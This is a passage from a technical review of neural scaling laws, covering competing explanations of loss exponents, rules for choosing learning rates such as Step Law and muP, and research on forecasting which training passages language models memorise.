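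Changing the architecture should not change the exponent as long as the new network also learns quickly within its usable context. The coefficient may change, so one network can be much better than another at every amount of text while both improve at the same rate. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and models based on short token sequences to have smaller exponents, because the number of possible contexts grows too fast for these models to learn each one.

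A network could also do better than the theory predicts. In earlier experiments with artificial languages, convolutional networks, which apply the same filter at every position, learned from less text than expected from the correlations between pairs of tokens. Transformers on the same task behaved as predicted. Nobody has shown the same advantage on natural language, but the result means that γ/(2β) is not a limit on every learner.

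### The disagreement with Liu and Gore

Liu and Gore challenge these exponents most directly, with a single value of about one third. They accept that 0.14 to 0.19 matches the early part of language-model training, but say that the loss later falls faster. When they let the exponent vary in fits to four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. They suggest that both theories may be right at different stages. Early in training, a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens, and the statistics of the text control how fast it improves. Later, its predictions become concentrated on a few tokens, and the mechanism Liu and Gore propose controls the rate instead.

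The floor may account for some of the gap. Liu and Gore subtract a fitted floor from every loss, while Cagnetta and colleagues do not. In the invented example above, that difference alone changed the exponent from 0.18 to 0.33. Fitting both sets of runs the same way would show how much disagreement remains.

The two groups also study different quantities, training time and the amount of distinct text. Liu and Gore derive an exponent for training time and extend it to data by assuming that every step uses new text. Cagnetta and colleagues varied the amount of distinct text and trained their networks on it repeatedly, trying 8 to 20 passes in most cases. An experiment could separate the two effects by training on samples of different sizes for the same number of steps, and then on one very large sample for different numbers of steps. If each theory is right about the quantity it studies, the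 exponent for distinct text should differ between TinyStories and WikiText, while the exponent for steps should be close to one third on both.

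## Several mechanisms that produce the same curve

Besides the theories of Cagnetta and colleagues and of Liu and Gore, there are three other proposed explanations of why loss falls as a power law. Each starts from a different idea of what a network gains from more text or more parameters: a finer picture of the data, a longer list of skills, or more room to keep its concepts apart. Since they all lead to a power law, finding one in the loss does little to show which explanation is right.

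### Finer coverage of a data surface

A colour photograph contains many thousands of numbers, but photographs of one object under different lights and from different angles vary in only a few ways. These possible photographs form a manifold, a surface with d dimensions inside a much larger space. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, assume that a trained network is accurate at its training examples and interpolates between them on this surface. Its loss then depends on how far apart the examples are.

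Halving the spacing on a surface of d dimensions takes 2^d times as many examples. If the network fills each gap with something close to a straight line, its error shrinks as the square of the spacing. The loss grows as the square of the error, so it shrinks as the fourth power of the spacing:

excess loss ∝ D^(−4/d)

For example, if d = 10, using 1,024 times as much data halves the spacing and reduces the excess loss to a sixteenth, so the exponent is 0.4. The same argument applies to model size if extra parameters let the network divide the surface into smaller pieces.

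Bahri and colleagues tested this by using one network, the teacher, to label artificial data for another to learn. They set d by changing the number of inputs to the teacher, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. The relation between dimension and exponent was less clear on standard image datasets. Merging CIFAR-100's hundred classes into broader categories left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the CIFAR-10 images changed it a lot. Both results fit the idea that the exponent depends on the shape of the input data and not on the labels.

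These tests do not show that the account applies to language. Text consists of separate tokens, with no obvious smooth surface between them. Bahri and colleagues define the surface using the network's internal representations, which could be smooth even for text, but then d has to be measured from a trained network.

They also describe a second way to get a power law, the variance-limited regime. Suppose a small network trains on far more data than it has parameters. Its loss approaches the lowest possible for its size, and the remaining gap comes from random error due to the finite sample. The variance of that error falls as 1/D, so the gap shrinks with an exponent of 1, whatever the data. Similarly, if the dataset is small and fixed, the loss approaches its limit as one over the network's width. Experiments with several architectures and datasets gave exponents close to 1 in both cases.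 But Bahri and colleagues consider the first regime, which they call resolution-limited, closer to how people train real networks.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed ones first. If the k-th skill is needed for a fraction p_k of tokens, their assumption about frequency is

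p_k = c × k^(−(a+1))

where c makes the fractions add up to 1. Suppose that lacking a skill adds a penalty Δ on every token that needs it. A network that has learned the first n skills pays this penalty only for the later ones, so

excess loss = Δ × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ Δ × c × ∫ k^(−(a+1)) dk, from n to infinity = (Δc/a) × n^(−a)

With a = 0.5, c is about 0.38, so 38% of tokens require the first skill and 0.038% require the hundredth. A network with 100 skills lacks the required skill on about 7.7% of tokens, and one with 400 skills on about 3.8%. If a missing skill adds 2 units of loss on each token that requires it, the excess loss falls from 0.15 to 0.08. Quadrupling the number of skills halves the excess loss, consistent with the exponent of 0.5.

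Two more assumptions relate the number of skills, n, to model size and the amount of data. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size and the exponent for size is a. If the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the last skill it learns has just that many examples in the data. Then n is proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), and the exponent for data is a/(a+1). In the example, going from 100 skills to 400 takes 4^1.5 = 8 times as much text. The exponent for data is 0.5/1.5, or one third, and Liu and Gore derive the same value from a different mechanism.

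To test the account, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed the formula with a = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. But the exponent for training steps was 0.45, well above the predicted 0.29. This was partly because learning time grew more slowly than expected as subtasks became rarer. It scaled as frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. Correcting for this raises the prediction only to about 0.35. The limited number of subtasks probably explains much of the remaining gap, since the excess loss must reach zero once all 500 are learned instead of following a power law indefinitely.

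The prediction also depends on how quickly networks learn rare skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) considers a case in which the time to learn n skills is proportional to n. The exponent for steps is then a instead of a/(a+1), although the skill frequencies are the same.

### Looking for skills in a language model

Michaud and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the Pythia models. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped tokens whose loss depended on the model's parameters in similar ways. The tokens in many groups had something recognisable in common, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall with rank in the same way as skill frequencies.

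The Pythia losses had an exponent of 0.083 for model size, so the group sizes should have fallen as rank to the power −1.08, but the measured power was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and regard the two values as roughly agreeing. But an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any model-size exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, so the measurement would have agreed equally well with the exponent of about 0.35 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. On the artificial subtasks, where the true power was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

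The exponent of 0.083 is also doubtful. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the same losses with a floor, and the exponent nearly doubled. The group sizes fit the higher value at least as well.

The relation between the two exponents is a better test because it doesn't require identifying the skills. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the account predicts a data exponent of 0.25 from the size exponent of 0.34, close to their fitted value of 0.28. With the refitted constants, it predicts 0.26 from a size exponent of 0.35, but the fitted data exponent is 0.37. Michaud and colleagues, writing before the refit, considered the published exponents too messy to test the relation conclusively. The refit counts against this version of the account, though a different assumption about learning speed could reconcile the two.

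Loss on most individual tokens also fell at several model sizes rather than in one jump. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens need several skills, but acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites some evidence for jumps from Kangaslahti and colleagues, who sorted examples into groups and found sudden improvements that the average loss had hidden. This supports the idea of separate skills but doesn't show that frequency determines the order in which models learn them. *Neural Dynamics* also lists other explanations for the order, including that some skills are prerequisites for others.

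### Many features in few dimensions

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. In a model of width m, at most m directions can be at right angles to one another, but the vocabulary alone may require tens of thousands. The model can represent more than m features by using directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition. This causes interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates the others that overlap with it.

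Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that narrow models perform worse because of this interference. When many directions are spread as evenly as possible in a model of width m, the square of a typical overlap is about 1/m, or about 0.001 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00025 at a width of 4,000. The loss from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so it also scales as 1/m, which gives an exponent of 1 for width.

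They tested this with a small network that compresses a list of feature values into m numbers, then tries to restore it. They controlled how often each feature occurred and used a form of weight decay to control how many features the network represented. With strong weight decay, the network kept the most frequent features and dropped the rest. The loss then followed a power law only if the frequencies did, with an exponent of about a, as in the skill account. When the network represented every feature, the exponent stayed close to 1 for a wide range of frequency distributions and rose only when the frequencies were very uneven, with a above about 0.5.

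Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as features and found that the squared overlaps in the layer that scores the next token fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The exponent relating loss to width was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from the exponent relating loss to model size.

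This is the most direct evidence from language models for any of the three accounts, because the predicted value of 1 could not be adjusted to fit the data. However, directions chosen at random also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the overlaps show that the tokens are well spread out without showing that interference causes the loss. Wider models in these families are also generally deeper, so some of the improvement with width may come from depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the part of the loss due to depth falls at a similar rate.

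The variance-limited argument also gives an exponent of 1 for width. It applies to a network much wider than its small dataset requires, while the other explanation applies to a network too narrow for the number of features it represents. The fitted exponent alone is not enough to tell which condition held.

### A power law from data without one

In the skill account and in many theories of simpler models, the power law in the loss comes from a power law already in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain one. They took 8,192 points and joined pairs at random, so that each point had about 13 neighbours. They then generated random walks, which start at one point and repeatedly move to a neighbour, choosing each with equal probability. They trained small transformers to predict the next point in a walk.

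Neither the network of points nor the walks contain a power law. All the points have similar numbers of neighbours, so the walks visit them about equally often, and the dependence between two steps of a walk fades exponentially with the distance between them. The loss still followed a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size with the data fixed and 0.75 for data with the model size fixed. An exponential curve fitted worse, with an average squared error about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times as large for data.

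This result shows that a power law in the loss does not imply a power law in the data. It is also hard to reconcile with the skill account. If learning each point's neighbours is a skill, the network needs all these skills about equally often and should learn them at about the same time, so the loss should drop suddenly. Power-law frequencies in text could still shape the loss of language models, however, and Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a power law might develop inside a network even when its data has none.

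Random error in counting explains part of the result. A program that estimated the probability of each move by counting would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D because of this error. This is the variance-limited exponent of 1, which requires no power law in the data. The transformers' exponent was lower, at 0.75, so counting error alone does not explain it.

Barkeshli and colleagues then moved towards real language in steps. They trained two-layer transformers on text generated from word-pair frequencies, then on text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally on real web text.

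| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks, about 1,000 points | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random walks, about 8,000 points | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from word pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponent for size roughly halves between word pairs and web text, while the exponent for data changes less. So the data can affect the exponent even if it doesn't cause the power law. Liu and Gore cite this study to support their view that power laws can arise without power laws in the data, but it doesn't support one third as a universal exponent for data. Their derivation doesn't strictly cover the random walks, because it applies when one or a few outcomes are much more likely than the rest, and a walk has about 13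 equally likely next steps.

The exact values are tentative because the models were small, the random-walk results depended on a careful search for good hyperparameters, and the fitted exponents changed with the range of points included in the fit.

### Explaining an exponent and predicting one

All three accounts can make sense of the refitted Chinchilla exponent of about 0.35 for model size:

| Account | What an exponent of 0.35 would mean |
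|---|---|
| Data surface | The surface has about 11 dimensions, since 4/11 ≈ 0.36 |
| Skills | The k-th skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−1.35) |
| Superposition | The exponent for width is about 0.88, close to the predicted 1 |

The first two accounts explain the exponent only after somebody has measured it. If it had been 0.20, researchers would have concluded that the surface had 20 dimensions or that the skill frequencies fell as k^(−1.20). To predict the exponent, they would have to measure the dimension or the frequencies first, without using the loss. Michaud and colleagues instead took the exponent from the losses and then checked whether the groups of tokens were consistent with it. The superposition account implies a particular number, so it could have failed, but the Chinchilla losses were public before anyone made the comparison.

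*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* uses the skill account's formulas to predict scaling exponents from word frequencies. It obtains 0.25 for size and 0.20 for data, which correspond to word frequencies that fall as rank to the power −1.25. The predicted size exponent is the magnitude of this power minus 1. A magnitude of 1.15 would give 0.15 and one of 1.35 would give 0.35, so a modest error in measuring word frequencies can more than double the prediction. Liu and colleagues measured a magnitude close to 1 for tokens, which would give an exponent near zero.

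It is not always clear which measured exponent a theory has to match. For training time on the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues report exponents between 0.037 and 0.06, far below Liu and Gore's 0.31 to 0.37. Liu and Gore subtracted a floor, measured time by adding up the learning rates of the steps, and used different text to measure the loss. The skill account implies an exponent of 0.077 if a is 0.083, not far above Michaud and colleagues' range, while an exponent of one third falls within Liu and Gore's. Matching a measurement is much easier for a theorist who can choose the method after seeing both results. According to the same paper on word statistics, exponents vary widely between studies, and no derivation is likely to account for them all.

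Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws as an open problem for a theory of deep learning. A convincing solution would give the exponent for a corpus, and a way to measure it, before anyone trains a model on that corpus.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Researchers could test the accounts by changing only how often each part of the data appears. They might build two training sets from the same long list of separate facts or small tasks, with the k-th item appearing with frequency proportional to k^(−1.2) in one set and k^(−1.4) in the other. They would train models of the same widths and depth on both sets, with enough text that more would barely help.

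Making a model four times as wide at a fixed depth gives it about 16 times as many parameters. Under the skill account, 16^(−0.2) ≈ 57% of the excess loss should remain with the first text and 16^(−0.4) ≈ 33% with the second. Under the superposition account, about 25% of the excess loss due to width should remain with either text. The data-surface account also suggests that the same share should remain with both texts, because repeating some examples more often does not change the number of dimensions, but calculating that share requires a value for d.

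A version of this experiment that needs less compute would use a single width, large enough not to limit the loss, and vary only the amount of text. If the skill account is right, the exponent for data should be 0.17 for the first text and 0.29 for the second. If Liu and Gore are right, it should be close to one third for both.

When Michaud and colleagues varied the frequencies of artificial subtasks in small networks, the exponents changed, though not by exactly the predicted amounts. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on small networks, the frequencies mattered when the network dropped rare features and mostly stopped mattering when it kept them all. Because small networks can produce either result, the useful test is to vary the frequencies for language models. Liu and colleagues compared existing families of language models but did not change the frequencies.

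### Different mechanisms in different regimes

Liu and Gore's suggestion that their theory and that of Cagnetta and colleagues describe different stages of training could extend to the other accounts, with each holding in its own regime. Different mechanisms can also operate at the same time on different parts of the loss. Liu and Gore write the loss as a floor plus three terms:

loss = floor + A/τ^(1/3) + B/m + C/ℓ

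Here τ is training time, m is width, ℓ is depth, and A, B and C are fitted coefficients. Superposition explains only the width term. Liu and Gore attribute the depth term to layers that do similar work, so that adding layers averages out their errors. If width and depth increase in proportion, the number of parameters grows as the cube of either, and the last two terms together give an exponent of one third for model size. Because width and training time have separate terms, an explanation of one can be right alongside an explanation of the other.

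Some pairs of accounts do compete, because they predict different exponents for the same quantity in the same models. Assigning them to different regimes helps only if someone can tell which regime a model is in without looking at its exponent. Otherwise, a theorist can explain any failed prediction by saying that the model was in another regime.

Two of the studies come close to meeting this condition. In the variance-limited regime, either the dataset or the model is far larger than the other, which a researcher can check before training. In the small network of Liu and colleagues, the regime depends on the fraction of features that the network represents, and they could measure this from its weights without knowing how the loss changed with width. But they could not predict exactly where one kind of scaling changes to the other. For language models, Liu and Gore say that the boundary depends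 on how concentrated the model's predictions are, but they do not specify where it is. That concentration is easy to measure at any checkpoint. If researchers fixed a threshold using one family of models, they could use it to predict when the exponent for training time should change in another.

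## The best learning rate, fitted and derived

The best learning rate is useful for comparing the two kinds of prediction because researchers have both fitted a rule for it using thousands of training runs and derived one from how a network's layers add up their inputs.

The learning rate controls the size of the updates during training. If it is too low, the network learns slowly and finishes with a higher loss than necessary, and if it is too high, the updates overshoot and training can fail. The best rate is the one that gives the lowest final loss, and it changes with the size of the network. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues trained simple image classifiers with 256 to 8,192 units per layer. Under the usual settings, the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results on the widest. A laboratory can try a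 dozen rates on a small model but not on its largest one, so it needs a rule for choosing the largest model's rate.

### A rule fitted to thousands of runs

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 3,700 language models, which took nearly a million hours of GPU time. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes and noted the best pair. They then fitted power laws to the results from 1,912 runs:

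best learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

best batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, but N now excludes the embedding layer. The batch size is measured in tokens. This is Step Law, the power law that Zhang and colleagues compared with the settings selected using NCPL.

For a model with about 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Step Law gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues kept this case out of the fit and tested it by training 120 such models with different settings. Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09% above the lowest they found, while those from four earlier rules gave losses 0.37% to 0.95% above it. Step Law also came within 0.5% of the lowest loss on mixture-of-experts models, and within 0.25% when they changed the training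 text, in one case to a mixture with more than half code.

These errors are in the loss, which changes little near the best settings, so the predicted learning rate could be quite inaccurate without raising the loss much. The comparison with earlier rules also favours Step Law, because all the runs lowered the learning rate to the same very small final value. Li and colleagues found that the more common practice, stopping at a tenth of the peak, lowers the best peak rate. Some of the earlier rules' error therefore probably comes from the schedule. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) points out that Step Law predicts only the peak rate, under one fixed schedule.

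Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted a formula of the same form to mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. Their exponents were −0.22 for model size and −0.35 for data. With ten times as much data, their formula cuts the best learning rate by more than half, whereas Step Law doubles it.

Batch size probably explains part of the conflict. Zhou and colleagues fixed it at 4 million tokens, whereas Step Law's batches grow with the amount of text, and larger batches make updates less noisy, which allows a higher rate. But batch size could explain the whole conflict only if the best rate rose slightly faster than the batch size, and a common rule of thumb for these optimisers is that it rises only with the square root of the batch size. The schedule probably matters too, since Zhou and colleagues held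 the rate constant after warm-up. Their formula explains 96% of the variation in their own data, so, as with the Kaplan exponent, the quality of the fit did not reveal the problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is empirical and suggest trying to derive it in future work.

### Deriving the rule for width

Yang and colleagues derived a rule for how the best learning rate depends on a network's width. They require each update to change a layer's outputs by an amount that does not depend on width. In a very wide network, the outputs would diverge after a few steps if the change grew with width, and the layer would hardly learn if the change shrank.

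Each output of a hidden layer starts as a sum over the n units of the layer before:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Before training, the weights are random and independent of the inputs. The n terms in the sum therefore have random signs and largely cancel, so the sum grows only as √n. Starting with weights of size 1/√n keeps the sum about the same size as n grows.

An update behaves differently, because the training program calculates it from the inputs. The gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight's input, so the changes tend to push all n terms in the same direction and their effects add up instead of cancelling. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, however large its gradient. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, then

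change in output ≈ n × η

For this to be the same at every width, η must fall as 1/n.

Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.01. One step then changes an output by about 256 × 0.01 = 2.56. At width 4,096, the same rate would change it by about 41. Dividing the rate by 16, to 0.000625, brings the change back to 2.56.

The embedding layer needs a different rule. Its learning rate stays the same as the network gets wider, because the layer looks up one vector for each token and doesn't sum across the width. The full set of these rules, called the maximal update parametrisation (muP), also includes smaller starting weights in the last layer and stronger downscaling of the attention scores.

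Yang and colleagues tested muP on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They chose its settings by random search on a model of width 256 with about 40 million parameters, and the search took 7% as much compute as the large run. The large model's validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model they trained with GPT-3's original settings. The second model also used a different form of attention and less precise arithmetic, so the difference in loss may not be due to the settings alone. In a translation experiment, settings copied from a model a quarter as wide worked well with muP, but training with them diverged without muP.

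Simon and colleagues cite copying hyperparameters from small models to large ones as one way theory already helps practitioners. The table compares muP with the fitted rules, assuming that doubling the width at a fixed depth quadruples the parameter count.

| Rule | Best rate after doubling the width | Best rate with ten times the text |
|---|---|---|
| Step Law | 37% of the old rate | 203% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 74% | 45% |
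| muP, hidden layers | 50% | No prediction |

The fitted rules use one rate for every layer and describe a model's size only by its parameter count, so they cannot distinguish a wide, shallow model from a narrow, deep one. Li and colleagues regard this as harmless, because the best settings stayed within a narrow range when they varied the shape of a 429-million-parameter model. Within that range, however, the best rate was lower for the wider models. It was 0.00195 and 0.00138 for the two models of width 1,280, and 0.00098 for all three of width 2,048. The rate therefore fell by a factor of 1.4 to 2, while muP predicts 1.6. The evidence is weak, since neighbouring rates on their grid differ by a factor of 1.4, but it suggests that width has an effect that Step Law leaves out.

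### What muP leaves to measurement

The derivation gives the factor of 16 in the example but not the 0.01. Finding the 0.01 requires training small models, but one small width is enough, whereas fitting Step Law required runs at many sizes.

The effect of training length on the best learning rate also has to be measured. *Tensor Programs V* reported that settings carried over reasonably well to longer runs, but later work found that longer runs need lower peak rates. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) kept the width at 256 and found that the best peak rate falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of steps, so a run eight times as long should use half the rate. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a similar exponent, −0.32, for a 208-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion to 166 billion tokens, and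 says there is no clear theory of the effect. A laboratory using muP for a long run therefore takes the exponent for width from a derivation and the exponent for training length from a fit.

The best batch size is less settled. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites evidence that it grows with the amount of text, as in Step Law, but *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports that studies disagree on whether it depends on the amount of text or on total compute.

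Yang and colleagues did not expect the best weight decay to transfer from small models to large ones, because the right amount of regularisation depends on both the model and the amount of data. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) argues that the quantity to transfer is an effective learning rate, which depends on both the learning rate and the weight decay.

### When the small model's rate is good enough

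The theoretical guarantee that muP will work is limited. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate, once adjusted for width, approaches a constant as the network gets wider. The proof covers only networks whose layers are all linear, and real language models also have nonlinear layers. The speed of convergence matters too, because if the best rate is still changing at widths small enough to test, it will predict the best rate at larger widths poorly.

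Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, derived how quickly the best learning rate must converge with width for copying it from a small model to save compute. Suppose the loss at width n is above its infinite-width limit by an amount proportional to n^(−α), and the best rate differs from its own limit by an amount proportional to n^(−β). Near the best rate, the loss rises as the square of the error in the rate, so copying the rate from a model of width n adds loss proportional to n^(−2β). Copying makes better use of compute than tuning the large model directly only if 2β is greater than α, meaning that this added loss shrinks faster with width than the gap between the loss and its limit.

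The best learning rate does not always carry over from narrow networks to wide ones, even under muP. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network on an artificial task, the best rate jumped abruptly at width 8,192, and the rate chosen on narrower networks was clearly far from the best one for wider networks. For language models, they conjecture that most of the fall in loss comes from a few dominant directions in each update. In their account, these directions behave almost identically at every width and so determine the best rate, while the remaining directions improve wider models without changing the best rate much. Their measurements on transformers fit this idea but don't establish it.

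Fitting did better in the largest direct comparison of the two methods. Zhou and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with their fitted rate and once with rates transferred under muP. The fitted rate gave consistently higher scores on MMLU and on CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese. However, the muP runs also used additional rules for weight decay and training length, and for depth in the larger model. The result is therefore evidence against the combination of rules, and the 1/width rule may not be what lowered the scores.

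### Whether the derivation explains the success

The derivation assumes that updates stay aligned with a layer's inputs, so that their effects add up across the whole width. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured this alignment in Llama-style models and found that the assumption holds only briefly at the start of training.

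They compared the relative size of an update (its size as a fraction of the weights) with the relative change it causes in the layer's outputs. At the start of training, the same relative update should change the outputs about four times as much in a network 16 times as wide. muP compensates by making the relative update a quarter of the size. But this difference between the networks soon disappeared. The wide network then needed relative updates as large as the narrow one's, so muP's were too small.

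One reason is that each batch held about a million tokens, far more than the width of any layer. Each token's contribution to an update lines up with that token's input, but the contributions from all the other tokens interfere. When the batch is much larger than the width, the interference dominates and the simple argument for 1/width no longer applies.

The rule still worked because of weight decay. After enough steps under AdamW, the relative update settles at a size proportional to √(η × λ), where λ is the weight decay. Dividing η by 16 and leaving λ alone therefore keeps the wide network's relative updates at a quarter of the size, and Kosson and colleagues found that the best learning rate then transferred poorly. It transferred well when λ was also multiplied by 16, which keeps the product unchanged and returns the updates to full size. Several earlier groups had noticed that muP needed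 this adjustment but didn't know why.

On this account, the lower learning rate helps mainly by keeping the first updates small, as an extra warm-up would. Kosson and colleagues tested this by not dividing the learning rate and instead adding a warm-up that started at a sixteenth of the usual rate and rose roughly exponentially. The learning rate again transferred well, though the warm-up could need tuning and training was somewhat less stable at high rates. A longer ordinary linear warm-up did not work as well.

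Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point to a different part of muP, the embedding layer. They tried all 16 combinations of four differences between muP and a standard setup, and found that this layer accounted for nearly all the benefit. Training became unstable when the embedding layer's learning rate fell as 1/width. Keeping that rate constant made the standard setup transfer about as well as muP, and lowering it under muP brought the instability back. Their standard setup already divided the hidden layers' learning rate by the width, so the experiment shows which of muP's other rules matters, but not why the 1/width rule for hidden layers works. The results are therefore compatible with the findings of Kosson and colleagues.

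Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant gain from tuning the embedding layer's learning rate separately. Their single fitted rate falls more slowly than 1/width as models grow, which may be why it was not too low for the embedding layer.

In the worked example, 0.000625 can be a good rate at width 4,096 even though the reason given for it stops holding early in the run. The explanations lead to different predictions for other runs. The original derivation implies that 0.01 is far too high at that width, while Kosson and colleagues' account implies that it can work with the right warm-up, as the undivided rate did in their test. A laboratory relying on the original explanation could also leave the weight decay unchanged and find that the small model's best rate no longer suited the large one.

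## Forecasting which passages a model will memorise

A forecast of loss, accuracy or the best learning rate is a single number for a whole training run. Someone whose address appears in the training text needs to know whether the finished model will reproduce that one passage. Researchers can forecast fairly well how much a model will memorise in total, but they are much worse at forecasting which passages it will memorise.

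### What counts as memorised

Most of these studies use some version of the definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A passage is extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when given the k tokens that precede it in the training text. The model chooses the most probable token at every step, so its output is deterministic.

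A model can pass this test without having memorised anything, for example by continuing a list of consecutive numbers it has never seen. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on them. The problem is worse for short continuations. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), OLMo 2 32B reproduces ten-token endings of unseen Wikipedia passages about 24% as often as it reproduces endings from its training text.

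Near copies also make memorisation harder to define, because a model can complete a passage that was not in its training text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed a 304-million-parameter model's memorised passages from the training text and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed 48% of those passages when the filter removed only exact 50-token matches, but under 2% when it removed anything that shared five consecutive tokens with a memorised passage. Deleting a private passage may therefore not prevent a model from reproducing it if similar text remains.

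### How much a model memorises in total

Carlini and colleagues tested four GPT-Neo models, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from the Pile. They deliberately included many passages that occur often in the Pile, and checked whether each model could produce the last 50 tokens of each passage. The share of extractable passages rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, and a straight line against the logarithm of size explained 99.8% of the variation. The line is fitted to only four models, and it must bend eventually because the share can't exceed 100%. Starting from 40% at 1.3 billion parameters, the line would reach that limit at about 2 trillion.

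The share also rose steadily with the number of copies of a passage in the training text and with the length of the prompt. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. The share was much lower for passages chosen at random, where the largest model completed 7% and the smallest 4% after 950-token prompts.

These trends are less regular in other model families. Among T5 models, which learn by filling in gaps, passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to complete than passages with 159 to 196, apparently because many in the first group were mostly blank space. Among OPT models, memorisation also rose with size but was far lower. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorised less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, although OPT's training text overlapped with the Pile. OPT's makers had removed duplicates, but Carlini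 and colleagues could not tell whether this or the change in text explained the difference. A curve for total memorisation therefore needs refitting when the training data changes, as a loss curve does.

Later studies mostly confirm the trends. *Shared Path* (2025) finds that memorisation in multilingual models also increases with prompt length and model size, except that the largest MT5 model memorised less than expected. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models need fewer repetitions of a passage to memorise it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measures memorisation in bits and reports predicting the total with an average error of 1.7% across passage lengths.

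*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) separates passages that a model completes only when given their own opening from those it would produce in many contexts. Both kinds increase with model size, but larger models increasingly reproduce text by generalising from common phrases or near copies, so the increase is not all memorisation. For four-token names, up to 90% of the extractable cases did not count as memorised under this stricter measure.

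### Using a smaller model as the forecast

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model that takes less compute to train can be used to predict which passages a large one will memorise. They used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence and compared the next 32 tokens it generated with the original. They counted a passage as memorised only if all 32 matched. They tested only the first 64 tokens of each sequence because running all the training text through a model takes about a third as much compute as training it.

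To forecast which passages a 12-billion-parameter model would memorise, Biderman and colleagues used the list of passages that a smaller model had memorised. They also tried using early checkpoints of the large model. The fully trained large model memorised 1.62% of the passages. Precision is the share of listed passages that the large model also memorised. Recall is the share of the large model's memorised passages that appear on the list. The compute shares in the table are approximate and exclude the compute used to test the passages.

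| Source of the forecast | Share of the full run's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished 410M model | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Finished 2.8B model | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
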